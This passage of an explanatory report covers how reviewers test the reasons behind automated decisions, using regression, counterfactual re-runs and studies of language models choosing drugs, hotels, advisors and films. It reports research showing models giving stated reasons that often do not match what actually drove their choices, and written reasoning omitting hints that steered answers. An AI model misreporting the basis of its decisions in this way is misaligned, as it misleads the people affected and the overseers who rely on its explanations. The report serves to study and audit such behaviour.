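Suppose the lender in the three-factor loan example keeps its formula secret but agrees to process invented applications. The reviewer makes up several hundred applicants, gives each one random ratings from 1 to 10, and collects the decisions. She then fits a *logistic regression*, which looks for the numbers b that make the observed approvals and refusals as likely as possible under

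log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × payment record + b₂ × card use + b₃ × credit history

where p is the probability of approval. The left-hand side is 0 when approval and refusal are equally likely, and it rises as approval becomes more likely.

The reviewer can recover only the proportions between the weights. If the lender doubled its coefficients of 35, 30 and 15 and also doubled the pass mark, every decision would stay the same, so no number of decisions could distinguish the two formulas. The overall size of the fitted coefficients depends on how consistently the lender applies its weights, which *social judgment theory* treats separately from the weights (*Error Parsing* sets out the terms). A loan officer who used the same proportions less consistently would have smaller fitted coefficients than the automated score. When a score is applied with perfect consistency, ordinary logistic regression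 cannot settle on finite coefficients, because larger ones always fit better, so the reviewer needs a version that penalises large coefficients.

The factors also have to vary independently. In real loan files, people who pay late often have a lot of card debt too. If the two always occurred together, any split of the weight between them would fit the decisions equally well. Even when the correlation between two factors is only 0.9, an ordinary linear regression needs about 1 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5 times as many cases to estimate either weight as precisely as it could if they were uncorrelated. A reviewer can avoid this problem by using invented applicants, but not by using past records alone.

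Inferred weights describe how someone decides, which may differ from how they should decide. *Guessing means*, from the University of Pennsylvania, gives a small teaching example in which a judge predicts a mark for each of six students from two other marks. A regression on the judge's predictions gives those two marks weights of 0.50 and 0.49, but the weights that best fit the students' real results are 0.71 and 0.33.

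### What people can report about their own weights

*Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) compared the weights inferred from two stockbrokers' ratings with the weights the brokers said they had used. Broker A chose 11 factors he would need to recommend a stock, such as its dividend yield and the trend in its profit margin. Each factor had two possible values, giving 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible companies. The brokers rated a balanced selection of 128 companies from 1 to 9 according to whether they would recommend buying the stock. Afterwards, each broker divided 100 points among the factors to show how important he felt each had been.

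Broker A's points were extremely close to his inferred weights, while Broker B's were less accurate. But Broker A's understanding of his own methods had limits. Only six of the 11 factors he had chosen had a significant effect of their own on his ratings. He had also recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach, but the correlation between their ratings was 0.32.

Broker A's apparent self-knowledge also depended on how Slovic measured importance. It was excellent when importance meant how far a factor shifted the average rating. Neither broker's points fitted well when importance meant the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explained, a measure that exaggerates the gap between large and small effects. Slovic considered this a reason to prefer the first measure, to the extent that one expects experts to have some insight into their own weights. That expectation is a reasonable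 basis for choosing a measure, but it would be circular to then use the better fit as evidence that experts have insight.

By 1971 there were several hundred studies of how people use information in judgments, according to Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's review *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in an influential paper that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and mostly infer their explanations afterwards.

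Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with better methods in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone chooses by weighing and adding up every attribute. Only 40% of their participants did so. The others used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. A regression that assumes full weighing may mismeasure how well such people know how they choose.

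In each of the three main studies, about 300 Americans made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they thought they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Around half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, so they could score perfectly by naming it. Excluding participants who used only one attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about whether they had used particular shortcuts.

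Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The people who had made the choices were more accurate than the observers, which suggests that they had some direct knowledge of their own weights and weren't only inferring them from their behaviour. They were also more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. A reviewer who reads old decisions without statistical help has to guess the weights from the choices, as the observers did.

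This weakens the argument that human officials are no better able than a trained model to state their weights. But choosing a home for yourself is different from deciding someone else's visa application under legal criteria, when the decision could be challenged in court. Slovic's task was closer to professional work, but he studied only two people. In contrast, Farber (2026), a student thesis, found limited self-knowledge among 471 people choosing between foods. But each person made only 27 choices involving nine attributes, so the inferred weights were probably imprecise, which would lower their agreement with the reported weights even if everyone reported perfectly.

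### Paired choices by language models

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) applied the method to language models. They asked models to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes. For public policies, the aim was the best five-year outcome for a community, and the attributes were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

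The study covered four model families: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. Each ran in a "non-thinking" setting, with little or no reasoning before the answer, and a "thinking" setting, with more reasoning. For each theme, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to infer the weights and another 100 to test them. They presented every problem in four versions, changing the order of the attributes and swapping the labels A and B, and ran each version three times. For each theme and setting, this gave 4,800 responses for fitting and 1,200 for testing. Each response consisted of an option and the single most important attribute, such as "A. Safety."

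The fitted equation was

log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

where p is the probability that the model chooses option A. Low counts as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1, and each d is A's level minus B's, so it runs from −2 to 2. The constant β₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option has the label A. Each attribute contributes its coefficient times its difference. Freedman and Toni call the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice the *driver*.

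The table below gives a worked example for one invented pair of policies, using the weights inferred for Qwen3-14B in its non-thinking setting. The weights are shares that add up to 1.

| Attribute | Weight | Policy A | Policy B | Difference | Contribution towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.399 | High | Medium | +1 | +0.399 |
| Compliance | 0.223 | High | Low | +2 | +0.446 |
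| Safety | 0.216 | Low | Medium | −1 | −0.216 |
| Ease of implementation | 0.162 | Low | High | −2 | −0.324 |
| Total | | | | | +0.305 |

Leaving aside β₀, the positive total predicts that the model will choose A. Effectiveness has a much larger weight, but compliance is the driver because the policies differ twice as much on it. An answer of "A. Effectiveness" would therefore count as a mismatch. This is a little harsh, since the two contributions are close and making the policies equal on either attribute would change the prediction to B.

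The shares don't show how often the model would choose A. It would choose A about 65% of the time if the real coefficients were twice the shares, and about 82% of the time if they were five times the shares.

### How often the models named the driver

Across the three themes, the fitted equations predicted 80.4% of the choices in the test problems. A rule that gave every attribute equal weight predicted 69.2%, and one that picked the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. The models therefore favoured some attributes over others, consistently enough for the pattern to carry over to new problems. But the attribute that a model named as most important matched the driver in only 61.0% of responses.

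The driver always supports the *predicted* choice, so if a model chose the other option and gave a reason in its favour, that reason could not match the driver. If the models always named an attribute that supported their choice, a match was possible in 80.4% of responses, and the overall match rate of 61.0% means they named the driver in about 76% of those (61.0 ÷ 80.4).

On the other hand, some matches were easy. If the study drew the levels evenly, then in about a quarter of the pairs each option was better on just one attribute and tied on the rest, so only one reason made sense for either choice. A model that chose the predicted option 80% of the time, and picked its reason at random from the attributes favouring its choice, would match in roughly half of all responses. The actual reports matched modestly more often than that.

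Some mismatches were also close calls like the one in the table. Freedman and Toni recalculated the driver for the option the model had actually chosen, and sorted the responses by the gap between the two largest contributions. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of responses in the quarter with the smallest gaps, and still differed in 11.0% of those in the quarter with the largest gaps.

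Models differed widely in how often they named the driver. GPT-5-mini in its thinking setting named it in 85.2% of responses on public policies, while GPT-5-nano in its non-thinking setting named it in 36.8% on software. GPT-5-nano's choices were still almost as predictable (86.5%, against 89.0% for GPT-5-mini), so a reviewer can't assume that a system with stable weights will report them well. Reports were better in the thinking setting for both GPT-5 models and Qwen3-14B, but worse for Ministral-3-14B, whose two settings were separately trained versions of the model.

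Freedman and Toni also gave the same pair to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to score how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. The scores were more consistent from run to run than the named attributes, but the top-scoring attribute matched the driver about as often, at 61.3%. In three of the eight settings, the models usually gave positive scores even to attributes on which the options were tied. These attributes may have been important in general, but they could not have favoured one option over the other, so the models seem to have confused something like a coefficient with a contribution.

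To check whether the models were naming attributes arbitrarily, Freedman and Toni replaced one drug attribute with an irrelevant one, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. In this task, the models named the irrelevant attribute as their reason in no more than 0.3% of responses, and the regression identified it as the driver of the choice in 1.1% to 1.6%.

When the accounts conflict, the removal tests are the most useful evidence about which one to trust. Freedman and Toni took 314 test cases in which the named attribute differed from the inferred driver, drawn from three combinations of model and theme. They then changed one attribute and ran the model again.

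| Change to the prompt | Choice changed after altering the inferred driver | Choice changed after altering the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The inferred driver was clearly the better guide to what would change the decision, but altering it still left about four in ten choices unchanged. Some of the changes after altering the named attribute were probably due to chance. When Freedman and Toni merely reordered the attributes, swapped the labels or reran the model, two responses to the same problem gave the same option only about 73% of the time.

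Unlike in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), nobody set the true weights in advance, so the fitted weights are estimates. The models in this study were also fairly small, and the problems were artificial. A further test on hospital cyber-security plans with six attributes gave similar results. The equations predicted 84.7% and 89.0% of two models' choices, and the named attribute matched the driver in 64.4% and 56.0% of responses.

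### Hotel recommendations

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked 12 language models to recommend one of five invented hotels to a business traveller, a family on a budget, or a couple who cared about sustainability. Each model handled 3,024 sets of hotels in the main experiment. They randomised seven features of each hotel and its place in the list, then used a linear regression to estimate how much each feature and position changed the chance of a recommendation.

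| Factor | Change | Effect, in percentage points | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 3.9 to 4.7 | +31.6 | 35.7% |
| Price per night | $129 to $249 | −30.0 | 33.8% |
| Eco-certification | Absent to present | +11.6 | 13.1% |
| Number of reviews | 45 to 2,100 | +8.3 | 9.4% |
| List position | First to fifth | −3.7 | 4.1% |
| Brand | Independent to chain | −1.8 | 2.0% |
| Latest review | 11 months old to 3 days old | +1.6 | 1.7% |
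| Management replies to reviews | Absent to present | +0.1 | 0.1% |

A factor's importance share is the size of its effect divided by the sum of all eight factors' effects, so it depends on the range of values the researchers tried. Raising the price from $129 to $189 lowered the chance by 21.4 percentage points. If $189 had been the highest price in the study, price would have had about 27% of the importance instead of 33.8%, even if the models had responded to each price in the same way.

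The models also gave a sentence or two of reasons with each recommendation. Baig and colleagues searched 35,223 of these explanations for keywords and counted how often each model mentioned each factor. They then ranked the factors by number of mentions and compared this with their ranking by inferred importance. The rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.85 for every model, so the factors a model mentioned more often were generally those with higher inferred importance.

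The exceptions, where the reasons did not match the weights, are more interesting for a reviewer. List position appeared in at most 0.7% of reasons, although being first was worth as much to a hotel as cutting its price by about $12 a night. The models also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, despite its 9.4% share. But brand, with a share of 2.0%, appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons. The 2.0% is an average over all 12 models, so that model may have given brand more weight. Keyword counts are also a crude measure, because they treat "although it belongs to a chain" the same as "because it belongs to a chain".

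Regression can detect influences that a review of reasons can miss, such as list position. A hotel's place in the list has nothing to do with its quality, but someone reading a single recommendation would see a plausible reason, such as a high rating, and no sign that the order had mattered. An English public body must give irrelevant factors no weight, so even a small effect of this kind could matter legally.

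Showing that a factor has no weight is harder. Baig and colleagues could rule out that management replies had an average effect larger than 1.5 percentage points in either direction, but they could not rule out a smaller one.

The audit has some weaknesses. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also provided the computing resources. The hotel names were supposed to have no effect, but a test found a small one. More importantly, the audit compares totals, which can match even when individual reasons are wrong. Suppose late payments decide half of a lender's refusals and card debt decides the other half, but the lender always cites the wrong one. Each reason would appear in half of the notices, matching its importance, but every notice would be false. Freedman and Toni's design can detect this error because it compares the stated reason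 with the inferred driver in each response.

### From a general pattern to one person's decision

An inferred weight describes a system's decision policy, or how it tends to respond across many cases. This can be what a reviewer needs if the complaint is about the system as a whole, for instance that it penalises self-employed people. It is much weaker evidence about why the system refused a particular person.

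An average weight may not apply to the case under review. Across all travellers in the hotel audit, belonging to a chain was equivalent to adding about $7 to the nightly price. For the couple who cared about sustainability, it was equivalent to adding $16.50, and for the business traveller the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Averaging over models hid even larger differences. List position had little effect on most models' choices, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash the first hotel had an advantage of about 26 percentage points.

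The average may not describe a rule that anyone used. For example, a lender might send applications at random to two teams, one of which refuses anybody with a poor payment record and the other anybody with heavy card use. A regression on all the decisions would give the two factors similar weights, although neither team weighed one against the other. If an applicant has both problems, the fitted weights can't show which one led to her refusal, but a record of which team handled her file would. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a separate rule to each participant.

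The results also depend on which factors the reviewer includes. Baig and colleagues discovered the effect of list position because they thought to randomise it. If a lender's model uses postcodes and the reviewer leaves them out, the effect of postcode may show up as a weight on income, since the two tend to vary together. Varying income at random would prevent this error, but the reviewer still wouldn't learn that the model uses postcodes.

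The equation's form is also an assumption, because a simple regression gives each factor one weight and adds up the results, while people and models may combine factors differently. Slovic's Broker A saw a high dividend yield as a good sign when profit margins were falling and as a bad sign when they were rising. An equation with a single weight for yield would average the two effects and could make yield look unimportant. By one of Slovic's measures, such combinations accounted for only 7% of the variation in Broker A's ratings, but by another they made up 27% of all the effects on those ratings. In a study of intuitive predictions, Birnbaum (1976) found that a piece of information had less effect when people had more pieces. If a lender's staff behave the same way, a late payment would count for more in a thin file than in a thick one, so no fixed weight would be right for both.

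Reviewers can add terms for such combinations, but this requires more data and they have to guess which ones to include. A good fit doesn't guarantee that they guessed correctly. Freedman and Toni tried two more flexible equations alongside their original one. Each predicted between 80.4% and 80.6% of choices, but the three disagreed about the driver in roughly 4% to 7% of the test problems. For an applicant whose case fell in that group, the reason would depend on which equation the reviewer used.

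Finally, the original equation failed to predict about one choice in five. In those cases, the weights favor the option the model rejected, so they are a poor basis for explaining its choice. Even a correct prediction shows only that the decision fits the general pattern. A reviewer who has the applicant's file and the original version of the system can test the decision more directly by changing one entry and running the system again.

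## Changing one recorded case and running it again

In a *counterfactual test*, a reviewer changes one part of the input to a decision and runs the system again to see whether the outcome changes. The result applies to the case under review, whereas a regression describes a pattern across many cases. The credit letter described earlier advised an applicant to ask for a much shorter loan. Running the same model again with only the loan term changed would show whether she would have been approved for a shorter loan.

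### The procedure

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide loan applications. The model refuses one and gives late payments as the main reason. A reviewer who wants to test that reason would:

1. restore the application exactly as the system received it, with the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same settings
2. run it unedited several times, to check that the refusal recurs
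3. change only the late payments, for example from "three late payments" to "no late payments"
4. run the edited application the same number of times
5. make an irrelevant edit of about the same length, in the same part of the original application, and run that version too.

Say she runs each version 20 times. The model refuses the original application 18 times, the version with the irrelevant edit 17 times, and the version without late payments 6 times. The late payments clearly mattered, because removing them led to 11 fewer refusals than the irrelevant edit did, a difference of 55 percentage points with a margin of error of about 25 points.

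If the refusal does not recur in step 2, the reviewer may have restored the wrong version of the system, or the original decision may have depended partly on chance. A model that refuses the unedited application in only 12 of 20 runs could have approved the applicant in another run. None of the stated reasons would then explain why she was refused rather than approved.

Step 5 includes an irrelevant edit because a language model may react to any change in its input. Without that edit, the reviewer might conclude that the late payments caused an effect that any edit would have caused. A points formula needs neither the repeat runs nor the irrelevant edit, since it always gives the same score for the same ratings and ignores everything else.

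The test measures influence, so it could show that late payments decided this case. It couldn't confirm a reported weight of 60% for late payments, because that percentage doesn't predict how many of the 20 outcomes should change.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A factor is *necessary* if changing it would change the outcome. It is *sufficient* if the outcome would stay the same when that factor is kept and the other changeable information is removed. The procedure above tests necessity, which is also mostly what an English judge considers when deciding whether an error affected the outcome. To test sufficiency, the reviewer would keep the late payments, blank out the applicant's income, debts and other details, and check whether the result was still a refusal.

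The earlier example of an applicant with two warning flags, a missed payment and an unverified address, shows why both tests are useful. Rule A required both flags for a refusal, and rule B required only one.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each flag | ½ | ½ |
| Is each flag necessary? | Yes | No |
| Is each flag sufficient? | No | Yes |

Two or three runs are enough to tell the rules apart, which the Shapley values could not do. But testing only necessity could mislead a reviewer about rule B. If she removed only the missed payment, rule B would still refuse the application, and it would do the same if she restored the missed payment and removed only the address flag. She might conclude that neither flag mattered, even though the lender had no other reason to refuse. To see that they did matter, she would have to test sufficiency or remove both flags together. With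 ten stated factors, testing every combination would take 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions of the application.

### What can prevent a re-run

A lender that trains its own model can store a copy of it. Many organisations instead send their cases to a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which decides when to switch it off. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, sets out the companies' policies. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. After the shutdown date, a model "no longer accepts requests through the standard API", in the words of OpenAI's documentation. (The API is the connection that customers' software uses.)

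Legal disputes often last much longer than that. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, the CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling that CK's explanation was inadequate. Even researchers who move quickly can lose access. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the provider withdrew four of the study's eight model variants a month after the measurements, so nobody can now run the study as specified. Anthropic has committed to preserving the parameters of its retired models, which keeps a re-run possible in principle, but a reviewer would still need access to them.

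Organisations may not notice in time that a model is being retired. Kim examined public software projects that had stopped using a retired model, and estimated that 82% of the switches came after the shutdown date, when it was too late to run any tests on the old model.

A missing prompt causes similar trouble, because a reviewer can't safely reconstruct the wording from memory. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a language model as a judge and measured how consistently it assigned labels. Two identical re-runs gave the same outcome label 96.7% and 93.3% of the time, or 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale that allows for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered agreement on that scale to 0.68.

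Some logs store only a *hash* of each prompt, which is a short code calculated from the text. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that does this by default to limit the data it keeps. A hash can confirm that a prompt someone produces is the original, but the prompt can't be recovered from the hash. Disorganised records can also prevent a replay. In a test described in *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a language model acting as auditor could replay all 44 decisions from organised records, but none when the same files were left unorganised.

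Random sampling is a problem even when the model and prompt are available. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and normally draws one at random. The *temperature* setting controls this randomness, and users can usually set it to zero, which should make the model always choose the most probable piece. But hosted models can still give different answers to the same question at zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Some models accept the setting but ignore it, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found with DeepSeek's reasoning model.

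In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) had eight models on a hosted service answer the same questions twice at temperature zero, giving 9,600 pairs of answers. The answer changed in 7.7% of the pairs, ranging from 2.4% for the most stable model to 12.3% for the least. If an applicant's case had a 7.7% chance of changing on each run, a reviewer who tested three irrelevant factors once each would get at least one false alarm about 21% of the time (1 − 0.923³). *M-GATE* (2026) reports that the variation remaining at temperature zero falls on items where two options are nearly tied, so the risk is higher for borderline cases.

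Organisations that run a model on their own servers can avoid most of this variation. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. With software that processes each request the same way however busy the server is, all 1,000 were identical. Settings that enforce this consistency reduce the amount of work a server can do by roughly a third.

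Some recording tools also offer a "replay" that does not run the model. Chejarla's system stores every answer, so a reviewer can check how it turned those answers into a decision. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents with a similar option, which reruns the surrounding software with the model's stored responses. Neither would help to test the effect of the late payments, because the model gave the stored responses to the unedited application. *NovaFabric* calls running the same prompt on a hosted model a month later "a new experiment". The recorder also has an option for changing part of a recorded run, but it is still experimental.

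Finally, an edit can make the case unrealistic. If the reviewer deletes the late payments but leaves a letter from a debt collector, the contradiction may affect the model's output. If she raises the applicant's income without updating the ratio of debt to income, the figures become inconsistent. She could update the ratio too, but then she would be testing two changes at once. Either test can be reasonable if she reports which one she ran. Replacing a value with "unknown" can also affect the result, since lenders may treat missing information as a bad sign.

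### Testing the three factors a model names

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to the reasons language models give for their decisions. The researchers work at BNY, a large American bank, and the tasks in their study resemble ones a bank might automate.

- *Recommending an advisor.* The model read a client profile with 18 fields, such as age, financial goals and investible assets, and chose one of 13 financial advisors.
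- *Monitoring prompts.* The model read a message to a chatbot and rated its risk from 1 to 5. Each message combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to bypass the chatbot's rules (a "jailbreak").

Each task had 100 invented cases. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The study counts each level as a separate model, making eight. All ran at temperature zero. With each decision, the model had to name the three factors that had influenced it most, in order, from a fixed list. The instructions were to consider both whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether that factor alone would determine it.

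To test necessity, Pawar and colleagues replaced one field of the client profile with the most different valid value, or deleted one risky passage. To test sufficiency, they kept one field and marked the other 17 as unknown, or kept one risky passage and deleted the others. They left the list of advisors and the ordinary request in every edited case, and ran each case three times. A factor's necessity score was the share of runs in which the decision changed, and its sufficiency score was the share in which the decision stayed the same.

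| | Recommending an advisor | Monitoring prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A correlation of 1 means the model listed its three factors in the measured order, and random ordering would average 0. Swapping two neighbours in a correct list of three gives 0.5, so the typical list was better than random but had at least one factor out of place. A single list also could not have matched both measures well. For advisor recommendations, the correlation between the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the named factors averaged only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

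The omission rates for advisors look worse than they are because the study compared the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed fields with the lowest-scoring of the three named factors. With that many fields and only three runs for each, some unnamed field was likely to get a high score by luck. On average, the three named factors had a necessity score of 0.584, against 0.561 for the three highest-scoring unnamed fields, so the models did about as well as someone who picked the best of the remaining fields after seeing the scores.

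The results for prompt monitoring would worry a supervisor more, because the stated reasons give the wrong idea of which risks drove the ratings. The models named jailbreak attempts most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had larger measured effects on the risk score.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose its factors but did not consistently help it rank them. In advisor recommendations, it left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of cases with reasoning off and 40% at the highest setting. In prompt monitoring, the rate fell from 25% to 3%.

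The study doesn't report how often the decision changed when the researchers repeated an unedited case (step 2), so some of the measured changes may be noise. One of its additional checks suggests that the noise could be substantial. With Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the researchers replaced the passage behind the top-named risk with one from a different category, and the rating changed by at least one point in 70.6% of runs. When they used a different passage expressing the *same* risk, it still changed in 31.1%. The same-risk passage may sometimes have been more or less serious than the original, but a reviewer who made only the first edit would have attributed the whole effect to the category of risk.

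### Supplying a fact that the model called missing

A language model's stated reason for rejecting an option is often that the option lacks something. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons by supplying the missing fact and asking the model again.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had to use short profiles of six films to decide whether the director of *The Hole* (1960) or of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall* (1921) and gave the reason that the profile did not mention the director's death.

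Rastogi then asked the question again under five conditions:

- with nothing changed
- with a sentence in the profile of *The Hole in the Wall* stating that its director died in 2010
- with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length in that profile, about a season of Chilean football
- with the sentence about the director's death in the profile of *The Subterraneans*, a film the model had not mentioned
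- with the irrelevant sentence in the profile of *The Subterraneans*.

The sentence about the director's death came from another film's profile, with the title changed. It was false, but the model's only stated objection had been that the profile did not mention a death. In the second condition, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence as its reason. In the other four conditions, it still chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. The missing fact had therefore affected the model's choice in this case, but adding it did not improve the answer, since the question was not about *The Hole in the Wall*.

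The full study used 1,264 such cases, built from a public set of questions, in three runs. The first run used three models and four options. The second used three other models, also with four options, and the third used the first three models again with six options. Rastogi ran the models without random sampling, and all 1,264 unedited repeats gave the original choice.

The table gives the number of cases in which only the first of two edits moved the choice to the edited option, followed by the number in which only the second did. The ratio of these two numbers, the *odds ratio*, is in brackets. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for twelve comparisons.

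| Comparison | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected option | 25 to 7 (3.57)* | 10 to 6 (1.67) | 32 to 15 (2.13) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at an unmentioned option | 17 to 6 (2.83) | 13 to 4 (3.25) | 22 to 5 (4.40)* |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or an unmentioned option | 34 to 18 (1.89) | 15 to 18 (0.83) | 51 to 25 (2.04)* |
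| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or an unmentioned option | 19 to 9 (2.11) | 11 to 9 (1.22) | 36 to 9 (4.00)* |

In the first run, supplying the missing fact at the rejected option changed the choice in 18 more cases than adding the irrelevant sentence did, or about 5% of the roughly 380 cases. The odds ratio was 3.57, but it rests on only 32 cases. The result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models, but it was not significant after correction in either of the other runs.

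Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect at the *unmentioned* option. A model that really judges options by whether their profiles mention a death should respond to that fact wherever it appears. In the first run, the effect at the unmentioned option was not significant after correction. It was significant in the third run, but that result depended on one model, Mistral-7B. No run showed a reliable effect at both options.

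The clearest result came from the third run, where the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice much more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to an unmentioned one. The rejected option is usually the model's second choice, so a small edit may be enough to make the model choose it. The irrelevant edit in the procedure therefore has to go in the same place as the edit to the stated factor. Otherwise, a reviewer could mistake the effect of placement for the effect of the reason.

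The two kinds of sentence differed in more than the missing fact, including in how natural they were for the model. In the third of cases where they were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. A second measure, the probability the model gave each option, supported the effect of the missing fact but showed the opposite effect of placement in the third run. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

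Errors in the software that reads models' answers can also change a study's results. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, an early version of Rastogi's program mistook the option a model had rejected for the one it had chosen. With that error, six comparisons would have passed the correction instead of four.

A reader could catch some false reasons by comparing them with the profile, without rerunning the case. About 32% of the specific rejections named a defect that the profile didn't have, such as a missing date when the text included one. This figure appears to come from a pilot with three models and 40 questions, so it is a rough estimate. A false reason may still have caused the rejection, if the model overlooked the date and rejected the option for lacking one.

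### Influences missing from the stated reasons

Testing each stated reason will not reveal an influence that the model left out. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can omit something that steered its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that newer models, trained to reason at length before they answer, often do this too. In such experiments, researchers add a detail that should not matter, like a hint about the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the detail. In 2026, developers generally treat written reasoning as useful for monitoring a model, but not as a complete account of what produced an answer.

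A reviewer who suspects that a factor influenced a decision can change that factor even if the record doesn't mention it. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes doing this for every applicant that an employer's software scores. The audit replaces the applicant's sex, race and age group with those of the favoured group, leaves the qualifications unchanged, and scores the application again. If the decision changes, the audit flags it for a person to review. This takes only two runs per applicant, and the auditor doesn't need to see inside the software.

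Despite the paper's title, Barach tested the audit on two datasets that contained no real hiring decisions. One came from the US census, and Barach treated an income above $50,000 as passing the screening. The other covered defendants scored by COMPAS, the risk tool in the Loomis case. Barach trained a simple statistical model on each dataset to simulate the employer's software.

On the census data, the edit changed 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.9% of all decisions went from rejection to approval, so most of the flagged cases were approvals that became rejections. This is surprising if the edit gave everyone the characteristics of the favoured group, as Barach describes.

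Barach reports that the size of the score change identified the affected decisions with an accuracy of 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Barach defined an affected decision as one that changed in the same re-run, so this is not independent evidence that the audit finds discrimination. Barach also recommends reviewing the decisions with the largest score changes first, and reports that the top 5% would include 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants. An auditor would not need this ranking, since the two runs already show which rejections became approvals.

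Barach also tried to identify the affected decisions by the share of each score's attributions that came from sex, race and age. This did worse than guessing, at 0.265, because a factor can make up a large share of the attributions for an applicant who is far from the pass mark. As in Bilodeau and colleagues' results, a large contribution was a poor predictor of what would change the outcome.

The explanations that accompany the flags are less reliable than the flags. In Barach's worked example, an applicant scored 28.1 and failed, but scored 66.3 after the edit. The program attributed 9.83 points of the difference to her sex, 7.16 to her age group and 4.52 to her race. These add up to about 21.5 points, but her score changed by 38.1. The total change comes from running the scoring model, while the separate figures come from a simpler linear model that approximates it. The auditor would have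 to change only the sex field and run the scoring model again to find out whether her sex alone had made her fail.

Changing a field also doesn't remove traces of it from the rest of the application. In the census data, women passed the screening at 7.8% of the rate for men. Barach reversed every decision that the edit had changed, and the figure rose to 44.9%, still far below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Much of the remaining gap came through education and weekly working hours. The audit counted these as legitimate qualifications, but they differ between men and women in the data. Re-running the model can show how much those factors affect the result, but the employer or a court has to decide whether they should count.

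## Experiments in which the true weights are known

When a reported weight differs from an inferred one, either could be wrong. Freedman and Toni had this problem when language models named one attribute as decisive and the fitted equation indicated another. Researchers can remove much of the doubt by choosing the weights themselves, training a model to use them in its decisions, and asking the model how heavily it weighs each factor.

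### Installing weights and asking for them

The main experiment of this kind is *Self-Interpretability*, by Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and two colleagues. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, and worked in five steps:

1. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make and five attributes to consider. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in floor area, ceiling height and so on.
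2. They drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A negative weight means that the character prefers less of it.
3. They worked out 50 choices for each character and trained the models on all 5,000. The training examples never stated the weights.
4. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and inferred the weights from those choices by logistic regression.
5. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers.

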